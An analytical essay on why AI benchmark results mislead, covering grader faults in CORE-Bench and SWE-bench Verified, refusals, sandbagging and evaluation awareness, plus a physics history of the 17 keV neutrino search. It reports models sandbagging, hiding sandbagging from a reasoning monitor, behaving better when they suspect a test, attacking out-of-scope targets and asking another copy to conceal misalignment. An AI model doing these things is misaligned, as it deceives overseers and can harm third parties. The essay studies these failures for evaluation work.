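Most of the faults in CORE-Bench were in the grading, rather than in the task as with Apple's River Crossing. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Late in 2025, the team behind the benchmark reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their standard harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the model with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and it scored 78%. He also noticed that the grader was rejecting answers that looked right.

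*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes three days of checking, which led the team to accept Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and remove a ninth task, raising the score to 95%. The percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard correspond to 19 of 45 tasks with the standard harness, 35 of 45 with Claude Code, and 42 of 44 after the corrections. One of the eight had presumably passed already, since 35 plus eight is 43. Only two of the ten failures with Claude Code were caused by the model.

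The rounding fault came from an attempt to grade fairly. Results can vary slightly from run to run, so the team ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. With three runs, the usual interval is the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. If the runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, the standard deviation would be 0.1 and the grader would accept anything from about 95.6 to 96.6.

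But some programs give exactly the same result every time, which makes their papers the easiest to reproduce. The standard deviation and the width of the interval are then both zero, so the grader was strictest with these papers. An agent that rounded its answer, like the one marked down for 96.12, would fail even though it had reproduced the result.

Other tasks were vague enough to have more than one reasonable answer, but the grader accepted only one. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the team had in mind. Anthropic gives a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks done by typing commands. If the instructions for a task don't specify where to save a script, and the grader checks only one place, a model can write a correct script and still fail.

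Sometimes a task's instructions don't match its grading. METR found several tasks in one of its own benchmarks that told the model to reach a certain score, while the grader required it to go above that score. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, and models that ignored the stated goal did better. The mismatch was milder in Apple's Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the fewest possible moves but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen points out that finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding a good one, so a model that followed the prompt could have done much more work for no extra credit.

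The task that the CORE-Bench team removed required the agent to download a dataset from a link that no longer worked. The team had checked every paper by hand when it built the benchmark, so the task was presumably possible then. Even a reference solution, a known correct answer that evaluators run through the grader, would not have revealed the problem unless somebody reran the whole task after the link broke.

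The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so it isn't fair to compare its 95% with the uncorrected scores of other models. Checking only the failures can also raise a score but never lower it, because it misses wrong answers that the grader accepted. For example, the CORE-Bench team mentions that the customer-service test tau-bench once counted empty responses as successes.

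### The harness and the grader together

The grading errors account for less of the improvement than the harness does. Changing the harness added 36 points before anyone had corrected a single task. But Claude Code was not better for every model, as these uncorrected scores show:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
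| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 with the standard harness, CORE-Agent, but much higher with Claude Code. The CORE-Bench team isn't sure why. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Opus 4.1 scored nine points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, but that could be luck, because nine points is only four tasks and each score comes from one run. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain with Claude Code is much too large to be luck.

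### Why strong models expose the faults

When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored only about 20%, and the grading errors were hard to notice. To see why, suppose that the grading rejects every answer on 9 of 45 tasks, and that a model can do a share q of all the tasks, faulty or not. It will fail the 9 faulty tasks and 36(1 − q) of the others. Of those failures, 9q are false negatives, because the model can do those tasks.

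If q is 0.2, the model fails about 38 tasks, and fewer than 2 of those failures are false negatives. Someone who read ten of the failures at random would have a good chance of finding only genuine mistakes. If q is 0.95, the model fails about 11 tasks, and between 8 and 9 of those failures are false negatives. The benchmark has the same faults in both cases, but they cause most of the stronger model's failures.

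A weak model also produces few correct answers for the grader to reject. The CORE-Bench team could not easily have predicted every valid method, and the ones it missed came up only when a capable agent tried them. The team concludes that automatic grading works for about the first 80% of a benchmark like this, and that people need to check the rest by hand. Failures are therefore least trustworthy near the top of a benchmark. If several leading models all stop at 80%, they may have reached the limit of the grader.

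### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

This seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs mentioned earlier. In each task, the model gets a real bug report from a public Python project and has to fix the code. The grader then runs tests from the original repair, which are hidden from the model. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

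OpenAI made the "Verified" version of SWE-bench in 2024 because the original had the faults described above. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* says the original tests were often too specific or unrelated to the bug, and many bug reports were too vague. Experienced programmers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

Those reviews still missed many faulty tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the bug report had not mentioned. The remaining seven had other problems.

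In one task, the model had to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model that added the support correctly but chose another name would fail before the tests checked its work. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The model received a description of only one, but the tests covered all three.

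The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. This ceiling is approximate, because some of the 82 tasks may be extremely difficult but possible, and the engineers did not examine the other 362. Still, it could plausibly explain why the top score had risen by only six points in six months.

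Models can also exceed such a ceiling unfairly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's private reasoning included the detail that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1, which evidently came from its training. OpenAI then found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some original repairs.

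A model that has seen the answers can pass even a faulty test, but passing doesn't show much programming ability. A model that had never seen the project could write an equally good repair and score lower. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had seen the answers.

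## When the model holds back or recognises the test

The cathode rays in Hertz's experiment cancelled the field that should have bent them, and would have done so whatever result he hoped for. An AI model, however, reads its instructions and may infer that it is being tested, what the test is for and what a high score would lead to. Two runs with the same tools, tasks and grader can therefore give different results because the model drew different conclusions about its situation.

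A model may openly refuse a task because its developer trained it to, or it may sandbag, giving poor answers on purpose. Both mainly undermine the claim that a model *cannot* do something. A model that recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would elsewhere. This mainly undermines the claim that it *does not* do something. All three problems can undermine the claim that a model does not *help people*, since participants in a trial learn little from a model that refuses, sandbags or becomes more guarded because it recognises the test.

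### Refusals that count as failures

Companies train their models to refuse requests that could help someone make a weapon, and tests of dangerous knowledge consist largely of such requests. If the grader checks only for the right answer, a refusal counts as a mistake, so a more cautious model looks less knowledgeable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%.

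These scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, a difference of 16 questions. Astra would have got about four of them right by guessing among the four options, and scored 70%. If it had answered the 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored 86%. The raw score therefore cannot show that Astra is below the warning level. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper bound, which seems sensible when the ability is dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would also give 86% here, but it assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the rest.

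A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version, which it has trained not to refuse. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. Refusals were evidently not the main reason for Astra's low score. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that a helpful-only model may still have some aversion to harmful tasks. But this aversion would probably appear across many tasks, which makes it easier to train away than sandbagging on only the few tasks that matter most.

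In a trial of whether a model helps people, it can be right to leave refusals in, because ordinary users would meet them too. But the result is then weak evidence of how much the model would help someone who knows how to get around refusals. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a method that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking query OpenAI had given them.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

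A refusal is usually visible in the log, but a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is also hard to measure because it means scoring below the model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compares a model's answers under two conditions. In one, the model learns that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or make it "unlearn" the ability through further training. In the other, there is no such threat. If the model does worse under the threat, it had the ability and held back.

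Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Because this kind of test has detected sandbagging before, a null result from it is some evidence that a model is not sandbagging.

GPT-5.5 gave such a null result. On two sets of questions it scored 100% with and without the threat. On a third it scored 99.6%, although the scenario rewarded a score below 50%. According to OpenAI, it was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. But on the third set, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with the threat and 0% of those without it. In some samples it described the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception.

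The scores show that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions and that this threat did not make it do worse, but not that it took the threat seriously. Apollo was trying to make the model believe that a high score would have bad consequences, and a model that thinks the scenario is staged may not believe this. It would then have no reason to give wrong answers, much as Hertz's beam had no field to bend it. The model may also have recognised a test for sandbagging and answered correctly in order to pass. In either case, its scores would be the same as those of a model with no tendency to sandbag.

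The other 48% of samples, which had fewer signs of awareness, help a little. Even if all the wrong answers came from these samples, the model would still have answered more than 99% of them correctly. So it did not need to write about being tested to answer honestly. But it could have recognised the test without saying so. This is one reason *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats counts of voiced awareness as a lower bound. OpenAI also interprets the result cautiously, as little behavioural evidence of sandbagging, and gives a reason not to make too much of it.

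The difference between 52% and 0% suggests that the threat itself led the model to recognise the test. That makes the problem hard to fix, because Apollo cannot remove the threat without removing the incentive to sandbag. A more believable threat might work, but the evaluator would still have to show that the model believed it.

### Looking for hidden underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether skilled evaluators could find sandbagging models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a password. Those two did much better with the password, so they still had the ability. The other team did not know which models these were and had 160 person-hours to find them by reading logs, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours,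 when it could also train the models.

| Stage | Sandbagging models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The team caught a different sandbagging model at each stage. After the first stage, it was confident that only one of the five models should be released, and that was the sandbagging model it had missed. This model had learned to imitate a weaker one, so its mistakes looked like those of a model that was doing its best. The first team had given some of the harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious.

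These numbers are far too small to estimate a detection rate. For one success in two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. But the game shows that a careful search can miss a sandbagging model and accuse harmless ones. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues say the team would probably have caught the second sandbagging model with more time.

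Real sandbagging might be easier or harder to find than the sandbagging in the game. The researchers had trained the models in the game to underperform, and the models could do so without reasoning about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, but it might also adapt to the evaluator's methods.

Psychologists have a test for people who may be faking an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to small language models. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 1%, so a score that low suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

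When researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured particular positions in the list of options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. An evaluator could notice that pattern even if the score looked normal, but a more capable model might also imitate a normal distribution of answer positions.

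A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, can still score well above chance. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which looks like the score of a somewhat weaker model. OpenAI had another model read Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, this monitor missed most of the sandbagged answers, although it caught nearly all of those by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can hide sandbagging, but not that it tends to do so.

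### Why good behaviour in a test may not count for much

Evaluation awareness can hide bad behaviour even when the model gives its best answer every time. As the first section explained, an evaluator needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing something a model does once in a thousand. If the model never does it when it recognises a test, only the conversations it mistakes for real ones count. The evaluator then needs about 6,000 conversations if the model recognises half of them, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

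Apollo faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 17 of 10,000 runs compared with 36 of 100. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo could not make the same comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

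More realistic tests should help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment, such as odd replies from a simulated user, from awareness that comes from the task itself. An evaluator can improve the environment. But many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody is likely to be giving to models yet, so for a well-informed model the task itself is good evidence of a test, however realistic the details.

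Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested directly. While a model runs, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to ideas such as "this is fake". In steering, researchers add or subtract such a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention evaluations much less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was.

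As with Thomson's better vacuum, a sceptic can ask whether the change created the effect instead of uncovering it. A model that is less alert to suspicious content might behave worse for that reason alone. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* offers some reassurance about the method. The researchers taught a model to use type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it handles) during tests but not in ordinary use, so they knew what steering should reveal. Steering then made the model write code in a test as it did in ordinary use. However, a coding habit may be simpler to uncover than a tendency to deceive.

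Test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how often several models carried out harmful requests when steered towards or away from test awareness. Steering Qwen3 away from awareness raised its rate on realistic requests from 20.1% to 41.8%, but the same kind of steering lowered QwQ's rate from 36.2% to 28.8%. QwQ was apparently more likely to carry out a harmful request if it took the request for an exercise.

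AISI faced the same ambiguity when it tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets on the internet that were outside its assignment, though the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised the simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But AISI also notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking such actions.

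### Whether voiced awareness changes behaviour

A model can mention that it is probably being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether voicing this awareness changes behaviour. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who compared reasoning with and without such remarks and also inserted text into the reasoning. They found that voiced awareness had only a limited effect on how open-weight models behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark.

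*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's own values can bias its answers, reports a much larger effect from telling models outright that they are being evaluated. When the researchers added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, nearly all the models they tested this way mentioned evaluation more often and showed less bias. The overall reduction in bias was large. The researchers argue that the models had not silently assumed a test before, because if they had, the note should have made no difference. That is reasonable, but the note may also have worked as a hint to be careful.

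OpenAI has some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol is not explained by voiced evaluation awareness, where a model says it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them in a simulated workplace. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a 53% difference. Astra voiced evaluation awareness more often (9.6% compared with 2.8%). When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model voiced it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The gap should have shrunk if good behaviour in the recognised tests had caused the improvement.

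The simulation was fairly realistic too. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

Unspoken awareness of being tested could still explain some of the difference. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The difference in type hints was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in a smaller one. The researchers had trained this behaviour in, so the result shows that it is possible but not how common it is. It still weakens the argument from Knecht and colleagues' result, because changing what a model writes about a test may not change whether it recognises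 one.

In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) concludes that it might become *more* worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to evade detection. There is some basis for this concern, since the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to have another copy conceal evidence of misalignment.

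Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is well behaved, a 15% chance that it misbehaves carelessly and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it. The test catches careless misbehaviour 95% of the time but flags the other two kinds of model only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance of any misbehaviour falls from 20% to about 7%. But the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises slightly, from 5% to nearly 6%, and now makes up most of the remaining risk. More clean results from the same test would not reduce the chance of hidden misbehaviour.

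METR would become more worried overall only if something else changed, such as later models becoming more likely to hide misbehaviour from the start. Training that penalises the misbehaviour a monitor can see might cause this by teaching models to hide it. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

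## How physicists show that an effect would have been seen

In 1985 John Simpson, a physicist at the University of Guelph in Ontario, reported evidence of an unexpectedly heavy neutrino. By the end of the year, five other groups had looked for it and published null results. The particle does not exist, but physicists took until about 1993 to agree on that, partly because none of the five groups had shown that its experiment could have detected it. An experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States did much to settle the question. Its physicists put a false signal of known size into their radioactive source and checked that they could find it.

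A surrogate signal is a false signal that experimenters feed into the apparatus. They then analyse the resulting readings as if they were real data. If they can't find the surrogate, a null result from the same apparatus means very little. If they can find it, and repeat the exercise often enough, the share of surrogates they recover estimates the test's sensitivity.

A surrogate can give false reassurance unless it passes through the same apparatus and analysis as the effect would, is no larger than the effect, and is no easier to detect. Hertz's magnet visibly moved the shadow in his tube, but it didn't test whether the battery's field reached the rays. A kitchen scale that responds to a bag of flour may still miss a pinch of salt. A short, sharp pulse is easier to find than the same energy spread over an hour.

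### What a heavy neutrino would look like

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino), which share a fixed amount of energy, Q. The electron can carry away nearly all of Q if the neutrino has almost no mass, but creating a neutrino of mass M uses up that much energy and leaves at most Q − M for the electron.

Simpson proposed that a small fraction m of decays, called the mixing probability, produced a neutrino with a mass of 17 keV, about a thirtieth of the electron's. (A keV is a thousand electronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass.) The spectrum, the number of electrons at each energy, would then be the sum of two curves. One would extend to Q, and a much smaller one would stop 17 keV below Q, producing a kink in the total at that energy.

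A review by Jaros (1992), *Searches for Massive Neutrinos in Nuclear Beta Decay*, gives the size of the effect. At an electron energy E below the kink, the heavy neutrino increases the count by a fraction very close to

m √(1 − M²/(Q − E)²)

For sulphur-35, the material most of the experiments used, Q is 167 keV and the kink should be at 150 keV. If m is 1%, the formula gives an excess of 0.45%, 0.78% and 0.89% at 2, 10 and 20 keV below the kink. The excess appears abruptly and then levels off. Random scatter in a count of N electrons is about √N, so measuring the spectrum to 0.1% takes about a million electrons at each energy. The apparatus also has to distort the spectrum by less than 0.1%, or in a way the experimenters understand.

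Simpson had implanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a silicon detector. Tritium's decay energy, Q, is only 18.6 keV, so the kink was near 1.5 keV, where such detectors are hard to calibrate. In *Evidence of Heavy Neutrino Emission in beta Decay*, Simpson (1985) put the mixing probability at 3%. Simpson and his student Andrew Hime later corrected for the electrons and crystal around each tritium nucleus, which lowered the figure to about 1.1% (Chen, 1994, *Experiments in Neutrino Mass and Mixing*).

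### Two doubts about the null results

All five groups that looked for the particle in 1985 used sulphur-35. Two used silicon detectors like Simpson's but kept the source outside the detector. The other three used magnetic spectrometers, which bend the electrons' paths so that only electrons in a narrow range of momentum reach the detector. The experimenters vary the magnetic field in small steps and count the electrons at each step.

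Every group reported an upper limit on the mixing probability below 1%. *Experimental Search for a Heavy Neutrino in the Beta Spectrum of S35*, by Altzitzoglou, Calaprice and colleagues at Princeton, put it at 0.4%. These limits seemed to rule out a claim of 3%, but Simpson thought the analysis could have hidden the kink.

One of Simpson's objections was that the groups had fitted their curves over too wide a range of energies. He pointed out that 45% of the effect appears within 2 keV of the kink, which agrees with the formula above. If a theory with no heavy neutrino is fitted to the whole spectrum, the curve runs too high on one side of the kink and too low on the other. According to Jaros, the largest gap between curve and data is then only about half the mixing probability. Simpson argued that gradual distortions of a few percent elsewhere in the spectrum could hide this gap.

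Simpson reanalysed the data of one Japanese group, Ohi and colleagues, using only about 4 keV on each side of the expected kink, and found a kink that agreed with his tritium results. But according to Franklin, the physicist Morrison traced this kink to Simpson's choice of range. Simpson had drawn a straight line through a small random fluctuation just above 150 keV and used it as the baseline for all lower energies. The line missed the neighbouring points by many standard deviations. Because a wide fit can hide a real kink and a narrow one can produce a false kink from noise, a 1987 Canadian experiment at Chalk River, which used nickel-63, tried both. It found upper limits of 0.3% with the wide range and 0.44% with the narrow one.

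The other objection applied to the magnetic spectrometers. Some electrons bounce off the detector and leave too little energy to register, and the share that does so varies with energy. Stray magnetic fields also affect how many electrons get through. Most groups could not calculate these losses exactly, so they multiplied the theoretical spectrum by a smooth correction, such as 1 + αE, and chose the value of α that best fitted the data. The objection was that α might compensate for the heavy neutrino's contribution as well as the instrument's faults.

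Chen, who worked on a later spectrometer experiment at Caltech, accepts that a free correction reduces sensitivity somewhat but denies that it can remove a kink completely. Judging by the numbers above, this is because a smooth correction could imitate the slow rise from 0.78% to 0.89%, but not the jump from nothing to 0.45% within 2 keV. The number of electrons counted determines how much of the jump would still stand out from the noise.

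### The case in favour of the particle

Meanwhile, the evidence for the particle grew stronger. In *New Evidence for the 17 keV Neutrino*, Hime and Jelley (1991) reported measuring the sulphur-35 spectrum twice at Oxford and finding an eight-sigma deviation each time, with a mixing probability of 0.84%. A group at Berkeley grew a germanium crystal containing carbon-14 and also saw a kink. All the positive results came from solid-state detectors, and no one had seen the effect with a magnetic spectrometer.

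In 1992 the physicist Bonvicini used computer simulations to check whether the published experiments could have missed a kink. He found that large smooth distortions could hide a kink or imitate one. The correction in the Chalk River experiment was 2.5%, which he thought acceptable in a search for a 3% effect, but more work was needed to rule out a 0.8% effect. By his statistical criteria, all the null results he had examined were inconclusive, and the only credible positive result was Hime and Jelley's.

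Other physicists thought this too harsh on Chalk River. Jaros agreed that most of the early null results were too weak to exclude 1%, but judged that Chalk River's strongly refuted even the revised claim. In a review in *Progress in Atomic Physics, Neutrinos and Gravitation* (edited by Chardin, Fackler and Tran Thanh Van, 1992), Morrison pointed out that the correction used at Chalk River increased with energy, whereas Simpson's explanation required one that decreased. This is a good reply to Simpson, but it was still an argument about what the apparatus would have done. A more direct reply was to introduce a kink deliberately in a magnetic spectrometer and see whether it appeared in the measured spectrum.

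In a review that year, Hime wrote that physicists generally agreed such a demonstration would help, and mentioned two ways to do it. Experimenters could mix about 1% of carbon-14 into the sulphur-35, or make some of the electrons lose a set amount of energy. A group at Caltech had suggested the second method and already tried it.

### Caltech's foil and Argonne's carbon

The Caltech group stretched a strip of aluminium foil, 0.017 mm thick, across about a tenth of their sulphur-35 source. Electrons that passed through the foil lost roughly 15 keV, so the spectrum combined a large normal part with a small part shifted to lower energy. The foil also spread out the electrons' energies and scattered many of them away from the spectrometer, so the group expected the 10% covering to resemble a mixing probability of only about 1%.

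They ran the spectrometer for 48 hours, analysed the readings with the disputed smooth corrections, and saw a clear distortion. The best fit was a neutrino of 15.6 keV with a mixing probability of 2.5%, two and a half times what they had expected. Chen later refitted the data and got 2.3 ± 0.4%, and a more detailed simulation put the expected strength of the foil's effect at about 1.5%.

The foil test showed that a smooth correction does not erase every kink, because the false signal started at the source, went through the same spectrometer and analysis as a real one, and survived. But it was larger than the 0.85% the group was trying to exclude, and its shape was different. Franklin says one might legitimately wonder whether the apparatus could have detected a mixing probability of 1%. The mismatch between 1.5% and 2.3% also leaves the size of the false signal uncertain, so the test cannot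 show precisely how large an effect the experiment would miss.

The foil run was much shorter than the real search, so the search was more precise than the foil run's uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points suggests. Combining four sets of data taken without the foil, Chen reports a mixing probability of −0.05 ± 0.14%. The published version, *New limits on the 17 keV neutrino* (1992), gives an upper limit of 0.2% and rules out 0.85% at six standard deviations. The foil run makes these limits more believable, although it doesn't test them directly.

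*Evidence against a 17 keV neutrino from ³⁵S beta decay* (Mortara, Ahmad and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment at Argonne that used a silicon detector, the type that had produced most of the positive results. A magnetic field guided electrons from the source so that they struck the detector nearly head-on, and it returned some of those that bounced off. The experiment therefore needed no metal apertures to direct the beam. The group also measured the detector's response at three energies in the relevant range and needed no arbitrary correction.

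To make their surrogate, they put a drop containing carbon-14 on a thin carbon foil and deposited a much stronger sulphur-35 source over it. Carbon-14 emits electrons with energies up to about 156 keV, 11 keV below the maximum for sulphur-35. The mixture therefore produced a large spectrum and a small one that ended at a lower energy, the same pattern a heavy neutrino would produce. They had counted the carbon's decays before adding the sulphur, so they knew that it supplied 1.34% of the total. When they analysed the combined spectrum, they measured the carbon's share as 1.4 ± 0.1%.

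| | Caltech's foil | Argonne's carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected size | about 1%, later 1.5% | 1.34% |
| How the group knew | simulation | counting the carbon's decays |
| Recovered size | 2.5%, later 2.3 ± 0.4% | 1.4 ± 0.1% |
| Smooth correction in the fit | yes | no |

The carbon was also harder to detect than a heavy neutrino of the same strength. Just below its maximum energy, an ordinary beta spectrum grows roughly as the square of the distance from that maximum, so it starts very gradually. The heavy neutrino's share would grow as the square root of the distance, which makes a sharp corner in the spectrum. An analysis that can detect the gradual start should easily detect the corner.

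At 1.34%, the surrogate was still somewhat larger than the 0.84% Hime and Jelley had reported. The difference matters less than it did for the foil, because with an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, a signal of 0.84% would also have been clearly visible. With the pure sulphur source, the group found a mixing probability of −0.04%, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 0.08 percentage points each. Franklin considers the result clearly convincing, with good reason.

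### Tokyo's upper limit

A group in Tokyo dealt with the smooth correction without a surrogate. Using a magnetic spectrometer and nickel-63, they collected so many electrons in a narrow range around the expected kink that no plausible correction could have hidden it. Their upper limit on the mixing probability was 0.073%, less than a tenth of the claimed effect.

In nickel-63, a heavy neutrino should produce a kink at about 50 keV and an excess only below it. The group also chose the correction using only the data above 50 keV, which a heavy neutrino could not affect, and then extended the curve to lower energies. The curve matched the lower-energy data far better without a heavy neutrino than with a 1% mixture. If the correction had been hiding a kink in the original fit, an excess should have appeared below 50 keV this time, because the correction was chosen without those data. Bonvicini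 accepted that this experiment could not have missed the kink.

### A true result with weak support

The positive results also turned out to have ordinary explanations. Physics Today's *In Old and New Experiments, the 17-keV Neutrino Goes Away* (1993) reports that Hime was shocked by the Argonne result and went back to the Oxford data. About 1% of the electrons had bounced off metal baffles meant to keep stray electrons out of the detector. These electrons lost just enough energy to distort the spectrum where a heavy neutrino's effect would appear. Once Hime included them, the data fitted equally well without a heavy neutrino. Two physicists in Virginia had suggested this explanation in January 1992, but Hime had not paid it much attention.

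At Berkeley, the fault was electrical interference between the germanium detector and a ring around it meant to reject unreliable events. When the group stopped using the ring and took new data, their kink disappeared. Simpson still found it "very peculiar" that such different experiments had produced the same false signal, and in 1993 his own results were still unexplained.

The null results of 1985 were correct. The Princeton group reanalyzed its old data, calculating two of the distortions that the smooth correction had covered: electrons lost below the detector's noise and stray magnetic fields. The group no longer needed the correction, and the kink was still absent. It also took new data, and *New evidence against 17-keV neutrino emission in the [beta] decay momentum spectrum* gives a mixing probability of 0.01 ± 0.15%.

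Bonvicini had reason to call the earlier results inconclusive, because the published evidence made it hard to exclude a kink of about 1%. The one positive result that passed his statistical checks was false, but he had warned that the experiment had only partly measured its detector's response to electrons. Someone who simply trusted the null results in 1986 would have been right about the particle, but partly by luck. Physicists had better reason for confidence in 1992 and 1993, when they could say how large a kink they would have detected.

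### Electrons in a spark chamber

Some experiments supply their own surrogate for the effect being sought. Around 1960, physicists wondered why the muon, a particle like the electron but heavier, never seemed to decay into just an electron and a gamma ray. The most plausible theories predicted that, if there were only one kind of neutrino, this would happen about once in 10,000 decays.

In 1962, Bartlett and colleagues looked for such pairs, in which the electron and gamma ray should fly off in exactly opposite directions. Another muon decay also produces an electron and a gamma ray, but it emits neutrinos too, so the angle between the electron and gamma ray can vary. They detected these ordinary pairs, and the distribution of angles matched the theory, which showed that the apparatus could register an electron and a gamma ray together. Near 180 degrees they expected 4.2 ordinary pairs and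 saw five, which put the rate of the missing decay below 6 in 100 million.

One explanation was that there are two kinds of neutrino, one associated with electrons and the other with muons. Leon Lederman, Melvin Schwartz, Jack Steinberger and their colleagues tested this at Brookhaven in 1962. They fired protons at a beryllium target to make pions, which decay into muons and neutrinos. A wall of steel 13.5 metres thick stopped nearly everything except the neutrinos. A ten-ton spark chamber, in which charged particles leave trails of sparks, stood behind the steel. If there was only one kind of neutrino, the neutrinos that interacted in the chamber should have produced electrons as often as muons.

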